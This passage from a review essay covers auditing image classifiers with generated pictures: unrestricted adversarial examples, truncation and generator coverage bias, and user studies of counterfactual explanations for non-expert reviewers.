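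Researchers still disagree about why noise works. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) calls this an open problem and lists the manifold account alongside several rival explanations. One rival is that the noise looks meaningless to a reviewer but contains patterns that help predict the label. Supporters of this view trained a classifier only on adversarial pictures, using the wrong labels that the noise had produced, and it still worked on ordinary test pictures. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) cites theoretical work that proposes a geometric cause, linking vulnerability to the gap between the number of pixels and the much smaller number of dimensions of the manifold.

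### Hardened classifiers and generated pictures

One digit classifier came with a mathematical proof that changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could fool it on at most 5.8% of the test pictures. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) fooled it by generating new digits, which the proof did not cover, instead of adding noise to existing ones.

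The GAN generates an image from a latent code and a requested class. The search looks for a code that minimises a weighted sum of three terms. The first is low when the audited classifier mislabels the image. The second keeps the code close to a random starting point so that the images vary. The third is low when another classifier, trained along with the GAN, still recognises the requested class. This third term partly checks that the image keeps its intended label, and the search in the founding papers has no such check.

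Five people then labelled each picture, and the majority decided its label. For the digit classifier with the guarantee, 88.8% of the generated errors still showed the requested digit. This figure is not directly comparable with the 5.8%, because it is the share of apparent errors that people confirmed, whereas the guarantee limits how many test pictures noise can affect. Still, nearly 9,000 confirmed errors show that the guarantee does not extend to new pictures.

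Song and colleagues repeated the test on a CelebA gender classifier that had been trained against noise and was 97.3% accurate on ordinary faces. Noise fooled it 20.5% of the time, while generated faces fooled it 91.1% of the time, counting only faces in which most people still saw the requested gender. Poursaeed and colleagues did not make this human check on gender. The result suggests that generated faces can usually keep their label, at least when the requested gender stays fixed and a second classifier helps preserve it.

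The generated digits were only moderately realistic. When people saw one beside a real digit, they identified the generated one 77% or 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They identified noisy digits more often, 88% to 93% of the time, when the noise was strong enough to fool the classifiers about as often as the generated digits did.

Many of the errors were also specific to one network. A network of the same design with ordinary training correctly classified 95.1% of the confirmed digits that had fooled one noise-trained classifier, and the two classifiers with guarantees got 77.1% and 84.3% of them right. So an error on a realistic picture may still be better evidence about one set of weights than about the training data.

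Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial noise as the sum of many small changes to pixels. Song and colleagues explain their results in much the same way, except that the small changes are to the numbers in the latent code. An attribute vector has only thirteen numbers, which may be one reason its edits have to be visible to work.

A classifier can also learn to pass a particular audit. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that training on the generated pictures quickly protected a classifier against the attack by Song and colleagues, because their GAN does not change. The protection failed against a GAN that kept training against the classifier. If a developer retrains a classifier on an audit's pictures and repeats the audit with the same generator, any improvement may therefore not extend to other realistic pictures.

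### Mixing two pictures

An auditor can tighten or loosen the demand for realism and see how the errors change. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) limit the search to mixtures of two generated pictures. Their program, Mimicry, uses StyleGAN, which first converts a random code into a list of layers. The early layers control shape and viewpoint, the middle ones texture, and the last ones colour.

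Mimicry generates a picture of one class, say a 5, and asks the classifier for its second most likely answer, say 6. It generates a 6 and blends the two pictures layer by layer:

*w*′ = κ *w*₅ + (1 − κ) *w*₆,

with a separate κ for each layer. An evolutionary search adjusts these weights until the classifier finds both answers about equally likely. It uses up to 15,000 queries per picture, three times as many as the 2022 audits, and needs no gradients.

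About 20 people per dataset then said which classes they recognised in ten of the finished pictures. The table shows how often they recognised any class, the original class and the class that Mimicry blended in.

| Pictures | Any class | Original class | Blended-in class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.5% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| Clothing | 94.4% | 41.7% | 28.0% |
| House numbers | 86.5% | 24.0% | 32.5% |
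| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 47.0% | 8.9% |
| ImageNet (ten animals) | 71.1% | 18.8% | 6.4% |

Nearly all the digits were recognisable, but people were about as likely to see the new digit as the old one. If a picture is halfway between a 5 and a 6, an even split between the two is a reasonable output for a classifier. Weißl and colleagues measured how close each picture came to producing such a split, so their results don't include a failure rate.

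The comparison program, Sinvad, adds random noise to a generator's input code, so it has less control over the picture than Mimicry does. People recognised a class in only 58.9% of its CIFAR-10 pictures, and the original class in 25.5%. But on ImageNet, Sinvad preserved the original class more often than Mimicry did (24.3%), because it mostly blurred the picture and left the animal visible. The two programs use different kinds of generator, so Mimicry's stricter search does not fully explain the gap on CIFAR-10.

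### Pulling codes towards the average

Truncation is a more direct control. It moves a code *w* towards the average code *w̄*:

*w*′ = *w̄* + ψ(*w* − *w̄*).

At ψ = 1 the codes are unchanged, and at ψ = 0.5 each code is half as far from the average. Images generated from codes near the average tend to look more convincing and more alike.

In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) combined truncation with layer mixing. For each setting, they generated pictures until 25 of them changed the classifier's answer and stayed close to the starting picture. Two people then judged whether each was a valid example of its original class. *Yield* is the number of valid errors divided by the number of starting codes, and *diversity* is the average perceptual distance between the valid pictures.

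| Pictures | ψ | Starting codes | Valid errors out of 25 | Yield | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.0 | 504 | 11 | 2% | 0.194 |
| Digits | 0.6 | 455 | 20 | 4% | 0.152 |
| Digits | 0.5 | 448 | 17 | 4% | 0.143 |
| Clothing | 1.0 | 431 | 23 | 5% | 0.240 |
| Clothing | 0.6 | 392 | 24 | 6% | 0.166 |
| Clothing | 0.5 | 526 | 25 | 5% | 0.170 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 275 | 13 | 5% | 0.424 |
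| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 158 | 17 | 11% | 0.383 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 118 | 16 | 14% | 0.338 |

The yield, which Merabishvili and colleagues call a "fault rate", measures how productive the search is, not how often the classifier fails in use.

For digits, truncation hardly changed how many codes the search needed, and the gain came from the larger share of valid pictures. For CIFAR-10, the search needed fewer than half as many codes at ψ = 0.5, so the stricter setting made errors easier to find. Truncation brings the two pictures closer together before the search mixes them, so a smaller step may be enough to change the classifier's answer. The increase in valid CIFAR-10 pictures, from 13 to 16 or 17, could easily be due to chance.

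Lowering ψ from 1 to 0.5 reduced diversity by 20% to 29% across the three collections. Truncation may therefore give an auditor more usable errors for the same effort, but those errors will be more alike. The researchers also tried lowering ψ separately for each code until the starting picture was acceptable. This raised the yield to 9% for digits and 13% for clothing, but it stayed at 5% for CIFAR-10.

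### What the generator and the classifier both miss

The loss of diversity is greatest for rare kinds of pictures. If hardly anyone in a collection of faces wears an eye patch, a classifier trained on it has few examples to learn from and may well get such faces wrong. A generator trained on the same collection has equally few examples for learning to draw them, and the discriminator may score them as unrealistic because it has seen few real ones. The audit is therefore least likely to produce or keep the pictures on which the classifier is most likely to fail.

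This set-up is common. Weißl and colleagues trained three of their generators on the same images as the classifiers they tested, and the founding papers took the face classifier and its generator from the same collection.

Generators leave some things out. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) used a separate network to label every pixel in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real pictures with one of 336 kinds of object. A GAN trained on churches drew too few people, cars and fences. It left them out and filled the space with something else, rather than drawing them badly. When the GAN reconstructed a real photograph with a large figure in front of a church, the figure disappeared. If a classifier mistook churches for something else whenever a crowd stood outside, an audit with this GAN would be unlikely to discover it, however convincing the generator's pictures were.

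The discriminator offers little protection against a generator that leaves out some kinds of picture. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) distinguishes a generator's precision, its ability to make plausible pictures, from its recall, its ability to cover the variety of the data. A generator can reach high precision by drawing only a few kinds of picture well. The paper cites a proof by Arora and co-authors that a discriminator of realistic size cannot in general detect the missing kinds. An audit's realism score measures only precision because it rates one picture at a time.

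Automatic validity checks can have the same weakness. Riccio and Tonella were not surprised that such checks accept most pictures from generative models, since the checks and the models learn the distribution of the same data.

Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, show most clearly how a demand for realism can remove a group of people from generated images. They asked annotators to record the race they perceived in 1,000 photographs from FFHQ, a popular collection of faces, and in pictures from a StyleGAN2 trained on it. The annotators perceived about 4% of the faces as Black in both the photographs and the pictures generated without truncation, but 0% in those generated with truncation at ψ = 0.5. Annotators still rated the truncated pictures as better. When Black faces were the majority in the training data, truncation removed white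 faces instead, so it reduces the share of whichever group is rare.

If a classifier got 25% of that 4% wrong and 1% of everyone else, then in 10,000 photographs it would make 100 errors on the small group and 96 on all the others. An audit with the truncated generator could not find any of those 100 errors, even though its pictures would look better than those of an audit that could find them.

The argument has a limit, because a generator can combine familiar features in unfamiliar ways. AttGAN put a moustache on a woman although its training data contained few or no such faces, and the cathedral audit produced white skies that were absent from the classifier's training pictures. An audit is therefore more likely to miss failures involving features that are themselves rare, such as eye patches, than failures involving rare combinations of common features. But a strict realism score penalizes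 those combinations too, since they seldom appear in the real photographs used to train the discriminator.

### Training the generator on wider data

The natural remedy is to train the generator on a broader collection of images than the classifier's. Maluleke and colleagues provide evidence that this changes what a generator produces. They trained generators on three sets of 12,000 faces, in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the people looked Black and the rest white. Without truncation, each generator reproduced the proportions of its training set to within the margin of error. All three scored almost the same on a standard automatic measure of picture quality.

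Better generator designs also help. Bau and colleagues compared three GANs trained on the same bedroom photographs, using a score that is lower when the mix of objects is closer to that of the real photographs. The oldest GAN scored 428, the next 85 and StyleGAN 23, although even StyleGAN drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. However, the newest type of generator is not always the best choice. On digits and house numbers, Maryam and colleagues got more label-preserving errors from GANs than from a diffusion model.

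None of these studies tests whether a broader generator leads an audit to more real failures. Song and colleagues came closest by training their GAN on all the available pictures, including test pictures the classifiers had never seen. But they did not repeat the attack with a GAN trained only on the classifier's data, so the effect of the extra pictures is unknown. A direct test would audit one classifier with both generators and count the errors that people confirm for each rare group.

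Broadening the training data also changes the standard of realism, because the discriminator learns to accept whatever the new data contains. In the 2022 digit audit, adding broken digits led the search to produce scribbles. Human judges do not fully solve this problem. In the study by Maluleke and colleagues, annotators ranked pictures of white people as higher in quality than pictures of Black people, even when both were real photographs. An auditor who discards every face that judges find unconvincing may first lose the Black faces that a better generator supplied.

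Before relying on a generator, an auditor can check it with the reconstruction test that Bau and colleagues used on churches. The auditor collects real photographs of the unusual cases that matter for the classifier's use, reconstructs them with the generator, without edits, and looks for anything missing. If eye patches disappear, for example, an audit with that generator cannot cover them, and the auditor should run the classifier directly on the photographs.

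## Whether non-experts can use the results

An audit produces pictures and scores, and somebody has to decide from them whether the classifier is fit for use. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser wanted that person to need no technical training. Their case has four steps:

1. People who rely on a classifier often know little about AI or statistics, so they get little from confidence estimates or tests with adversarial noise.
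2. People get to know an unfamiliar system by seeing the circumstances in which it fails.
3. A realistic edit shows such a circumstance without technical terms.
4. These people can therefore judge the classifier's limits from the edits.

Del Ser and colleagues had developers and final users in mind. The developer of a face login might use the edits to decide what extra information to request from users. The final users included materials scientists and designers, who know their subject but not AI, whereas a patient looking at an X-ray knows neither medicine nor AI.

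Neither paper tested its pictures on reviewers from either audience. The 2022 results would also be hard for most end users to understand, because each audit comes with a three-dimensional scatter plot, two more diagrams of the Pareto front and a bar chart under every picture.

Many users probably lack a background in statistics. It is less clear what they learn from edited pictures, and other researchers have tested this with their own methods.

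### Edited X-rays and heat maps

The closest test is by Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*. They trained a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and it classified 91.7% of the test images correctly. They then trained a CycleGAN, a pair of GANs in which one makes healthy lungs look diseased and the other does the reverse. Adding a loss that favored edits that changed the classifier's answer raised the share of successful edits from 37.8% to 94.7%. Unlike in the founding audits, the classifier was used to train the generator, and each X-ray had one edited version instead of a Pareto front of them.

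The study had 118 participants, recruited online. Only eight reported experience in healthcare, though 43 reported some experience with AI. Each participant saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- the edited X-ray;
- a picture from LIME, which approximates the classifier with a simpler model around one X-ray and highlights the five patches that mattered most;
- a heat map from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the network from its answer and scores how much each part of the X-ray contributed.

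After a tutorial and a quiz, participants looked at 12 X-rays and moved a slider to fade each one into its explanation. They gave their own diagnosis and predicted the classifier's output, then learned the actual output. At the end, they described what they thought the classifier based its output on and answered questions about their satisfaction, trust and feelings.

The table gives the advantage of edited X-rays as an effect size, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. An effect of 1.5 means the average person shown edited X-rays would do better than about 93% of people given the other explanation.

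| Measure | Compared with LRP | Compared with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's answers | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what it relies on | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the classifier | 0.58 | Not significant |
| Confidence in own predictions | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Confidence in detecting pneumonia in future | 0.78 | 0.66 |

People with edited X-rays also felt less angry and more relaxed than those with LRP heat maps.

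These are large effects, but the prediction task favoured the edited X-rays. Each edit moved the picture towards the opposite of the classifier's output, which gave participants a clue that a heat map doesn't. The classifier must have classified lungs that became cloudier as healthy, and lungs that cleared as having pneumonia. Participants saw the classifier's output after every prediction, so they could have picked up this rule within a few X-rays.

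The written descriptions are better evidence, and they showed effects about half as large. Mertes and colleagues gave the full score to participants who mentioned cloudy lungs for pneumonia and clear lungs for health, since the dataset defines its classes that way. If the classifier had relied on something else, such as a hospital's marking on the film, a participant who noticed only the marking would have scored zero. So the study suggests that people can learn what a sensible classifier does, but an audit requires them to notice when a classifier relies on the wrong features.

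The edits were also meant to turn healthy lungs into diseased ones and vice versa, so the classifier's new answer should usually have been correct. The participants were not learning from failures, which the founding papers' argument requires them to do. The study also had no group without explanations, so it is unclear how much the edited X-rays add to seeing the classifier's answers alone.

Mertes and colleagues expect edited pictures to help most when the evidence is a texture, such as cloudiness, rather than the location of an object. Hair colour is similar, because a heat map that highlights the hair doesn't show which colour matters.

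### Finding a planted bias

*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler et al., 2022) set a task much closer to an audit by asking people to work out which features a classifier relied on. The pictures showed two kinds of computer-drawn animal, built from blocks, that differed in leg position. The researchers made colour correlate with the kind of animal, which helped the classifier when the legs were ambiguous. They also made block shape correlate with leg position. They could change each feature separately, so they knew which ones consistently influenced the classifier.

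One group saw edited pictures in which each animal changed gradually until the classifier's prediction changed. These pictures came from an invertible network, which can turn its internal code back into a picture exactly. Another group saw 50 unedited pictures, sorted into five columns by the classifier's confidence. Everyone then rated five features as relevant or irrelevant. The table shows the percentage of correct ratings.

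| Feature | Did the classifier rely on it? | Sorted pictures | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | Yes, less strongly | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance. Edited pictures helped people find the colour bias, which would matter most in an audit, but they also led more people to wrongly suspect that the background mattered. The researchers had planned only the overall comparison in advance, not those for single features. A third group, which saw highlighted regions for concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network, got 32.2% right, worse than guessing.

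The mistakes about the background arose because the edits changed its colour very slightly. Of the 21 participants who noticed the change, 12 concluded that it was relevant. AttGAN's side effects are often larger, so a reviewer who sees a man's hair become both blond and long may well blame the length.

Sorting unedited pictures needs no generator and only 50 queries, compared with 5,000 for one face in the 2022 audits. But it covers only what the collection contains. Fewer than 1% of CelebA's training pictures show blond men, so about two in three random sets of 50 faces would contain none. Edited pictures are most likely to be worth the effort for rare combinations like this.

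The participants were also a select group of lay people. All had a degree, and Sixt and colleagues excluded 145 respondents before they finished, for reasons such as failing a comprehension question twice or skipping a tutorial video. They then excluded 48 of the 240 who finished because their written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. A busy manager who looks only briefly at eight pictures may do worse than the remaining participants.

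### Smaller and mixed effects

*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations included any evaluation with users. The paper identifies three image studies that reported anything informative, and none settles whether non-experts can use such explanations.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether explanations helped people learn to tell bird species apart. Each explanation marked a region of one bird that, if swapped for a region of another, would push the classifier towards the other species. According to Delaney and colleagues, people who saw these explanations identified 77.8% of the birds correctly, against 71.1% for people who saw none. With only 26 participants, the difference was not statistically significant by the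 usual standard. The test also measured what people had learned about birds, not about the classifier.

In a much larger study by Cai and co-authors, 1,150 people drew everyday objects for a classifier to identify. When the classifier got a drawing wrong, seeing other people's drawings of the same object improved participants' understanding of the system. Seeing drawings of different objects, the nearest thing to a counterfactual, did not improve it. The third study, by Akula and co-authors, found that explanations improved results by 30% to 40%. But it divided 20 experts and 60 non-experts among ten conditions each, so each condition had two experts or six non-experts judging five test pictures.

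Studies that used lists of facts instead of pictures also had mixed results. Delaney and colleagues describe one in which people who had seen counterfactual explanations were better at predicting a simulated drink-driving app's answers to new cases, and another, about insulin advice for diabetics, in which people learned no more from counterfactual explanations than from no explanation. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), explanations that gave a single counterfactual value brought no significant improvement over no explanation, but explanations that gave a range of values did. An auditor could similarly show one face with several strengths of blond hair, so that the reviewer sees where the classifier's answer changes.

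Clinicians may prefer another kind of explanation altogether. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. The data were measurements over time, such as heart rate and oxygen supply, not images. For five synthetic patients, everyone saw three explanations:

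- *attribution*, which scores how much each measurement contributed;
- *counterfactual*, which shows different measurements that would have lowered the predicted risk;
- *rule-based*, which lists conditions sufficient for the prediction.

They rated their agreement with statements about each explanation on a scale from −2 to 2. Attribution came first:

| Average response | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule-based |
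|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The differences are modest, and those for trust and understanding were no longer significant when the clinicians rated each type in general at the end. Understanding was also self-reported. Still, the order is the reverse of that in the X-ray study, where edited pictures did better than two forms of attribution. A likely reason is that a nurse already knows what a score attached to "heart rate" means, whereas a lay person shown a highlighted patch of lung has to guess what is wrong with it.

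Of the 39 clinicians, 18 wanted to see several types of explanation together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend attribution as the main explanation and the other types as supplements.

### Trust and judgement

If an audit finds that a classifier misclassifies blond men, users ought to trust the classifier less, at least for blond men. Improving trust is therefore an odd aim for an audit, though Del Ser and colleagues write that understanding a classifier's behaviour improves non-expert users' trust in its output.

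For the X-ray study, Mertes and colleagues chose six X-rays that the classifier had got right and six that it had got wrong, so that participants would see every kind of outcome. Participants saw the classifier's answers but, in the procedure as described, were not told the correct diagnoses. Those shown edited X-rays trusted the classifier more than the LRP group did, even though it was wrong about half the X-rays they saw. They also felt more confident that they could detect pneumonia in future, but the study did not test whether they could.

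Mertes and colleagues suspected that some of the trust was unjustified, because the LIME group trusted the classifier about as much as the group with edited X-rays but understood it less well. This comparison is uncertain because the reported test statistic (−0.29) doesn't match its p-value (0.07). In the insulin study, people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong.

A better measure is whether people accept the classifier's correct answers and reject its mistakes. Someone who learns to reject everything understands the classifier's limits no better than someone who accepts everything. An audit that shows only failures encourages people to reject everything. A reviewer who sees eight misclassified faces in a row may not believe that the classifier is right 98% of the time.

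Understanding a bias may not be enough either. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues asked people whether a classifier was fit for deployment, and people said yes even when they knew it was biased. This is a problem for the last step of the founding argument. A reviewer can see exactly what is wrong and still not object, perhaps because nobody has said who would be harmed.

### What a reviewer can conclude from one edit

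Suppose a reviewer sees one randomly chosen man whose label changes to "female" when his hair turns blond. That is too little evidence to conclude that the classifier generally mislabels blond men, because one case is compatible with the label changing for anywhere between 2.5% and 100% of men. If the label changes for 9 of 30 men, the range narrows to between 15% and 49%.

Some of Sixt and colleagues' participants made the opposite mistake. They expected every picture to fit a hypothesis and dropped it at the first exception. One reasoned that if colour mattered, all the animals of one kind would have the same colour. Most people who argued this way missed the colour bias, while those who thought in terms of "more likely" coped better with exceptions. Reviewers of a face classifier also need to think in terms of likelihood, because a classifier with a bias towards blond hair will still label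 many blond men correctly.

A single edit also doesn't show whether the features it leaves unchanged matter. In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) give the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that a higher income would have changed the decision, but still can't tell whether skin colour mattered too. They therefore trained a GAN to make *alterfactual* images, which change irrelevant features as much as possible while keeping the classifier's prediction and certainty the same.

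They tried this on a classifier that tells ankle boots from sneakers. The counterfactual pictures added or removed the shaft of the boot, while the alterfactual ones changed the shoe's colour or the width of the shaft. In a user study, people understood the classifier's individual decisions better with alterfactual pictures than with counterfactual ones.

The search in the founding papers tends to discard pictures in which a large edit leaves the classifier's answer unchanged, keeping them only if they are unusually realistic. An auditor who wants to show that glasses make no difference has to generate those pictures separately. Doing this for thirteen attributes takes thirteen extra queries per face.

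### Choosing among a hundred pictures

A reviewer won't study a hundred versions of one face, so someone has to choose which ones to show. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser printed every tenth picture, and Del Ser and colleagues printed eight from each front. This choice can decide what the reviewer concludes. A vendor could pick eight edits that barely change the classifier's output, while a critic could pick the eight most embarrassing ones from the same front.

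The 2020 paper picks as best the picture where the curves for the probability of "male" and for f_gan cross, but this rule doesn't solve the problem. The authors checked it by "simple visual inspection", without independent judges. The rule can also select a picture that shows no failure. For example, if the curves for a man's photograph cross at 0.7, the classifier still gives him a 70% probability of being male.

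The preference for small edits is also open to question. Delaney and colleagues gave 42 people handwritten digits that a classifier had mislabeled and asked them to edit each digit so that the classifier would label it correctly. People made larger changes than four algorithms did, bringing the digit closer to a typical example of its class. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people don't explain by making the smallest possible edit. However, the participants were correcting a mistake, while an auditor edits an image to cause one. A smaller edit helps the auditor because it leaves fewer possible causes of the mistake.

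The selection would be fairer if the auditor wrote down a rule for it before looking at any results. For example, for each attribute, the auditor could show the weakest edit that changes the classifier's answer, or the strongest edit tested if none does. With thirteen attributes, the reviewer would see thirteen pictures per face, covering glasses and hats as well as hair, if the generator can edit them.

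### Pictures that need a specialist

Almost anyone can judge whether an edited face still looks like a man, but few can tell if an edited X-ray still shows pneumonia. A lay reviewer of X-rays can therefore see that the classifier changed its answer, but not whether the change was a mistake. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest using their edited retinal pictures to educate patients, who couldn't judge the pictures either, so someone with medical training would have to check each one first.

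Medical experience doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will notice a generated image, though. In *When expertise fails*, 31 dermatologists looked at three real photographs of vitiligo, a disease that causes pale patches of skin, and one generated by AI. Residents, who are still in training, spotted the generated picture more often than senior dermatologists did. The residents relied mainly on intuition, while the senior doctors named specific biological inconsistencies only after the researchers revealed the answer. A single generated picture is very weak evidence, but the result suggests telling medical reviewers that a picture is an edit and asking them to look for errors, instead of relying on them to notice unprompted.

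### A review session

Suppose a museum wants to count its male and female visitors by camera, and the head of visitor services has to approve the classifier. The auditor has tested each edit on 30 men and 30 women, chosen at random from photographs of consenting visitors. The session could run as follows, with invented results:

1. The reviewer looks at 50 unedited photographs, sorted by the classifier's output, with its mistakes marked. This shows how it does on ordinary visitors.
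2. The reviewer sees 24 pairs of faces. Each pair shows a face that the generator has rebuilt without changes and the same face with one edit. In half of the pairs the classifier's answer changed.
3. For each pair, the reviewer writes down every difference they can see and the gender they would assign to each face. Only then does the auditor reveal the classifier's answers.
4. The auditor gives the totals. Blond hair changed the answer for 9 of the 30 men, and glasses for 1.
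5. The reviewer predicts the classifier's answers for 20 new, unedited photographs, half of which it got wrong, and says which of its answers they would overrule.
6. The reviewer says where the museum should not rely on the classifier and what it should do there instead.

Reviewers give their own answer first because people may assume that the classifier reasons as they do. This happened often in a pilot for the X-ray study, so Mertes and colleagues had participants record their own diagnosis separately. The written differences help the auditor see whether more than one feature changed. If the reviewer writes "blond and longer hair", for example, the auditor knows not to report an effect of colour alone.

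To answer the last question, the reviewer has to connect the finding with a decision. They might accept the classifier for rough annual totals but not for comparing an exhibition that draws many Scandinavian tourists with one that doesn't.

The auditor could test whether the edits help by giving a second group of reviewers only the sorted photographs and comparing the two groups' predictions. A third group could review a classifier known to ignore hair colour. If they also report a hair-colour bias, the session itself is giving reviewers the idea.

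### Use in practice

Neither founding paper names a company, hospital or regulator that has used the method. Del Ser and colleagues call their examples of its use hypothetical. The clinicians in Brown and colleagues' survey judged a model similar to one already in clinical use, but the survey used synthetic patients and no edited images.

In the best-known discovery by ordinary users, recounted by Sixt and colleagues, Twitter users found without a generator that the site's automatic image cropping favoured white people over people of colour. This supports the idea in the founding papers that people without technical training can recognise a failure when they see one. It also suggests that access to the system and plenty of varied photographs can sometimes be enough to find one.

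Testing the founding papers' pictures on reviewers would not be expensive. Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one kind of explanation with their sorted pictures costs about £1,400, excluding software licences. That estimate is for online participants and computer-drawn animals. Using doctors would cost more, but the cost for faces should be similar because almost anyone can judge them.
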